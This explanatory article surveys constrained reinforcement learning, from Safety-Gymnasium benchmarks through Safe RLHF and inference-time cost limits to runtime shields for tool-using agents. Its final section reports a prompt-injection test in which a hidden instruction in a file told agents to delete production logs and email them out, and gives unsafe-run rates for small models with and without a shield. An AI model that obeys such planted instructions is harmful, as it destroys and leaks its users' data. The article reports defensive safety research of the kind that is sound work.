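### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

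Alex Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 to compare such methods on common tasks. Simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur a cost when they touch hazards. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed more sophisticated ones. The Lagrangian methods generally met cost limits that CPO, despite the theorem, missed because errors in its estimates accumulated.

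The successor, Safety-Gymnasium, dates from 2023 and sets a standard limit of 25 on the average cost of an episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used it to test several methods on 16 navigation tasks, with two kinds of robot, four types of task and two levels of difficulty. They trained each method five times, for three million steps each time, and ran every finished policy for 1,000 episodes. Besides PPO, they used SAC and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience. Counting the tasks in their results where the average cost was at most 25 gives:

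| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 16 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 52.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5 | 40.8 |
| SAC with PID | 6 | 86.7 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 2 | 58.0 |
| TD3 with PID | 9 | 51.9 |
| Utility-constrained policies (UCP) | 16 | 17.2 |

So the standard methods often exceed even the average cost limit they are trained to meet. PID updates helped TD3 a lot but barely helped SAC. Many of the violations are small, and the averages are uncertain because they come from only five training runs. For example, SAC with PID has an average cost of 86.7 on one task, with a margin of error of 158.6.

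In their own method, UCP, Moghimi and Ávila Pires add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget, so low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones. They acknowledge that UCP has no theoretical analysis. It also uses stronger critics than the standard methods, which could explain part of its lead.

They checked this by giving the stronger critics to a Lagrangian agent with the ordinary limit on average cost. On a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, its return was 36.7, compared with 15.4 for SAC-Lagrangian. But it met the limit on only five of the 16 tasks, and its highest average cost was 54.9. The agent earned much more reward with the stronger critics but still wasn't reliably safe, which suggests that the form of the constraint matters.

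On the same driving task, the Lagrangian agent stayed within the limit on average, with a cost of 19.2, but 29% of its episodes went over 25, and those averaged 48.1. UCP went over in 9% of episodes, which averaged 31.4, and its return was about a tenth lower. A version trained for a single budget went over in only 0.7% of episodes, with a return of 30.1.

Penalising only the excess over the budget means that the penalty weight can rise but never fall, because the excess is never negative. One bad stretch early in training then leaves the agent permanently too cautious. UCP tolerates a tiny violation so that the weight can come down. With a budget of zero, raising this tolerance from zero to 0.0001 increased the return on the driving task from 13.3 to 28.4, while the average cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.8.

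Other recent results are more favourable to price-based training. Yu and colleagues report that their method met its average-cost budget in all six of their settings. But results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the tasks have the same name. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that some researchers change the simulator's time step or turn off its random layouts, which can greatly affect both reward and cost. Lin and colleagues, for example, use a fixed layout of the driving task.

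Safety-Gymnasium also has tasks in which simulated animals and people run under a speed limit and incur a cost for exceeding it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that their trained agents tended to run too fast at the start, use up the cost budget, and then slow down to a safe speed. Many of these agents stayed close to their budgets, but a budget for the whole episode does not prevent speeding early on.

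## How are constraints applied to language models and the agents built on them?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text. The language model is the policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token.

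Nobody has to estimate the transition probabilities in text generation, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The state also contains the whole history, so the Markov property holds. One difficulty is the number of states, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. The other is that nobody can write down a formula that measures how good an answer is.

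### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the missing formula with a *reward model*. People compare two answers to the same prompt $x$, and a network learns a score $R$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

*BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of comparisons between answers. Its reward model gives each answer one score, at the last token. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Training then pushes the language model toward a high average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

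Annotators who can give only one ranking of a model's replies have to decide how much harm extra helpfulness justifies. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised reply is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that ethical limits are part of human language and that a constrained MDP is a natural way to model them.

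### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues take their MDP from Puterman's textbook and their constraints from Altman's. Their annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a separate cost model $C$. Rankings can show that one answer is worse than another, but not whether either is acceptable. The labels set the zero point, so harmful answers should have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

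The original goal is to maximise the average reward while keeping $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer. Dai and colleagues find this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They solve the problem with a primal-dual loop, using PPO to update the language model.

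The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the process three times. From the second round, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On the usual Elo scale, human judges' ratings of the final model, Beaver-v3, imply that they would prefer its answers to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

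The gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because the three rounds also added new data. A closer comparison applied ordinary RLHF to the first round's answers, using a single overall ranking. This improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Annotators also agreed less often on the single ranking (61.65% of the time) than when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately.

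Dai and colleagues also trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. Training with very low or very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and GPT-4 judged the models trained with weights of 1 and 2 to be worse than the Safe RLHF model. A different fixed weight might still work. The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the best policy for each weight unique, so in theory the constrained optimum is also the optimum for one fixed weight. Adjusting the weight during training may help because it finds this value, or because the changes themselves improve training.

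### Limiting rare failures

A limit on average cost can allow severe failures, especially when some costs are negative. If 95 of 100 answers each have a cost of −3 and the other five each have a cost of 50, the average is −0.35, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in twenty is very harmful. Markov's inequality can't bound the share of harmful answers here, because it requires costs that are never negative.

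*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a short proof that a limit on average cost is a weak constraint even when no cost is negative, as in the earlier example of the rare-disaster policy.

Successors to Safe RLHF tighten its requirement in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a high-confidence constraint. The constraint accounts for uncertainty about the average, but it still limits only the average.

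*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The new model should exceed any given cost level no more often than a reference model does. The paper reports more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and competitive helpfulness. If the reference model often gives harmful answers, the constraint allows the new model to do so too.

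Other work extends the method without making the limit stricter. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that accept images as input, and *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) drops the usual assumption that every interaction has a fixed length. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a new task. They start with a set of safe answers and measure how much less likely each becomes during fine-tuning. At most 5% of the answers may lose more than 0.1 in log-probability, a fall of about 10% in probability. At each training step, the algorithm makes the smallest change to the update that satisfies a smooth, stricter version of this limit. The guarantee requires exact gradients, but training estimates them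 from small random batches.

To test the method, they fine-tuned models on tasks where half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. They then gave the models 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful for the models fine-tuned to recognise the sentiment of a text.

| Model | Before this training | After ordinary training | After constrained training |
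|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint preserved each model's earlier level of safety, but that level was often poor. The 5% limit applies to how many safe answers become much less likely, not to how many harmful answers the model gives. The constraint also restricted learning on a harder task, school mathematics, where the smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 17.0% to 26.7% with the constraint and to 63.3% without it.

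### Applying the limit while the model writes

Retraining a model whenever the limit changes takes a lot of computation. LARA, the method Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes several candidate answers, and LARA picks the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

They find the price $\lambda$ in advance from a small set of prompts. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a risky answer, with reward 2 and cost 1, or a careful one, with reward 1 and cost 0. If the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 1, the best policy gives the risky answer with probability

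$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda-1}}.$$

With a penalty weight of zero, this is 73%. Lowering the average cost to 0.1 requires a weight of about 3.2. Raising the weight never raises the average cost, so a binary search can find the right value.

The formula only approximates LARA, because it describes a policy that makes high-scoring answers more likely, while LARA always picks the best of a few candidates. In tests with two small models, though, the calculated penalty weight was close to the right one. Lower weights broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Chittepu and colleagues call applying the same weight token by token a heuristic. Of all the methods they compared, Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

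Ji and colleagues are stricter and require the total cost of every answer to stay within a budget. They add the remaining budget to the state and give an infinite penalty to any text that uses it up. They prove that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one. The proof assumes costs are never negative, so a harmless sentence can't make up for a harmful one.

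Their program, InferenceGuard, looks for such answers as follows:

1. Sample several short continuations from the unchanged language model.
2. Use a small network to predict whether each continuation will finish within the budget, and how good the finished answer will be.
3. Keep the best continuations and repeat until the answer is complete.
4. If no continuation looks safe, avoid the tokens that failed and sample again.

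With a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within the limit, as did all of those from Beaver-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. The best policy would never exceed the budget, but the theorem doesn't cover this search, which tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a network that can make mistakes.

The methods that used a fixed penalty weight for cost often had a reasonable average cost, but none kept every answer within the cost limit. They were also too cautious on prompts whose answers were already safe. Another method kept its answers safe mostly by making them very short.

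### What the limit refers to

All the limits on $C$ apply to the cost model's scores, so any error in the scores is also an error in the guarantee. In the example with two answers, suppose the cost model gives the risky answer a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. The search for a penalty weight then stops when the risky answer has a probability of 20%. The measured average cost meets the limit of 0.1, but the true average is 0.2.

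Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 85.83% of test answers correctly. If half of all answers are harmful and the model errs equally often on both kinds, about 14% of the answers it passes are harmful. Training could increase this share, because a harmful answer that the cost model misses can still earn a high reward for helpfulness.

The fall to 2.45% in Safe RLHF is fairly strong evidence because people labelled the answers. InferenceGuard's 100% is weaker evidence because the same cost model supplied the costs for the search and scored the final answers. It shows that the answers satisfied the cost model, but people might still find some of them harmful.

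The measured effect of a limit can also depend on the judge. LARA's penalty clearly changed the results when learned reward and cost models evaluated the answers, but it made little difference to ratings from GPT-4o-mini. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini rated general quality instead of separating helpfulness from harmlessness, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. This is plausible, but agreement between learned models doesn't establish which judge's ratings are closer to human opinion.

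The average cost also depends on the prompts, which are the starting states of this MDP. If attacks become more common after release, the average can rise above the limit even though the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the price calculation on resampled prompts and choosing one of the higher results, but they don't prove that this is enough. Resampling also can't reveal new attacks that are unlike any prompt in the sample.

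### Is a separate limit better than a blended reward?

Defenders of a separate limit can accept these criticisms and point out that a blended reward relies on equally fallible judgements. With two models, a developer can compare the cost scores with human labels to see whether an error comes from judging harm or from weighing it against helpfulness. The developer can also tighten the limit without asking people to rank the answers again. The higher agreement between Safe RLHF's annotators supports this argument, and LARA shows that changing the limit may require only a new weight on the cost scores.

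However, the limit, an average cost of zero on a learned scale, is harder to interpret than a 5% limit on the delivery robot's failures. A developer still has to count harmful answers to find out what it permits. Separate labels can also be used without a separate limit, as in Dai and colleagues' own fixed-weight models.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward used in production that combines a penalty for unsafe answers, scaled to their severity, with a reward for help, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. In controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, models trained this way were safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, had less severe remaining failures and gave much more helpful answers.

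A blended reward can work well in a large commercial model, but much of the evidence for separate limits comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Because the studies used different models, prompts and judges, we can't tell from them which approach produces safer answers. There is better evidence that separate scores make the trade-off easier to inspect and adjust.

### Checking an agent's actions

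An agent can send emails, change files or spend money by calling software tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) models such an agent as a partially observable MDP, in which each action is either text or a tool call and the only reward comes at the end. Harm from tool calls is often easier to define than harm from text, because a program can check whether the agent deleted a file.

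Some checks use written rules instead of probabilities. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a company manual into temporal logic and then into a game, as in earlier shields. For example, a travel agent must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. MENTOR blocks calls that break a rule and suggests a next step. Small open models with MENTOR followed the rules better than proprietary models without a shield. Language models translate the manual, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prove the translation correct.

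In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove that their checker follows the formal meaning of those rules. When the checker denies a call, the program can search for a similar call that the rules allow.

Probabilistic checks are rarer. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study of them, *ProbGuard* (2025), which learns a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour and intervenes when it predicts a violation. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, which learns an MDP while the agent runs.

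Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, build a shield from logs that works with any language model. An engineer describes the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files and whether it has received confirmation. The actions are types of tool call, plus "halt", which hands control to a person. The method then computes an upper bound on the probability of harm within $k$ calls:

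$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $D(s)$ contains the permitted actions, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the probabilities consistent with the logs. The bound equals 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after a halt. It assumes the worst permitted choices and the worst probabilities, so the owner can replace the language model without recalculating the bound. If the bound is too high, the program forbids one action in one state and recalculates the bound.

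The range for each action depends on how much data there is for it. With 4,000 observations of an action, two possible outcomes, 100 state-action pairs and 95% confidence, the method can raise the probability of the worse outcome by up to 3.2 percentage points. If an action has too few observations, the method assumes its worst possible outcome.

This caution mattered in a simulated file system, where the logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. Because the logs contained no harm, a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, but an adversary then caused harm every time. The cautious shield prevented this while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

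Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same shield. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a hidden instruction in a file told it to delete the production logs and email them out. Three of the models gave these results:

| Model | Unsafe runs, no shield | Unsafe runs, shield | Tasks completed, no shield | Tasks completed, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
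| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3B model completed more tasks with the shield because it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The shield allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs across seven controllers, which puts the average rate of unsafe outcomes below 0.29% with 95% confidence. The tests used small models in one simulated environment, but the certificate doesn't depend on how capable the model is, as long as the description of the environment is correct.

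That description has to list every possible result of each tool call, include every detail that affects safety and define harm correctly. The chosen facts must also have the Markov property, meaning that once they are known, the rest of the agent's transcript doesn't change the probability of any outcome. If the rest of the transcript can shift even one percentage point of probability between outcomes, the bound can rise by one point per call. Over ten calls, it can rise by ten points, which is twice the 5% risk budget in the file-system test.

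Baheri and Wei check the Markov property by testing whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. They found no dependence on the previous state in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, they found a dependence in four of the seven cases the test could check. The test can reveal a missing fact, but passing it doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete.
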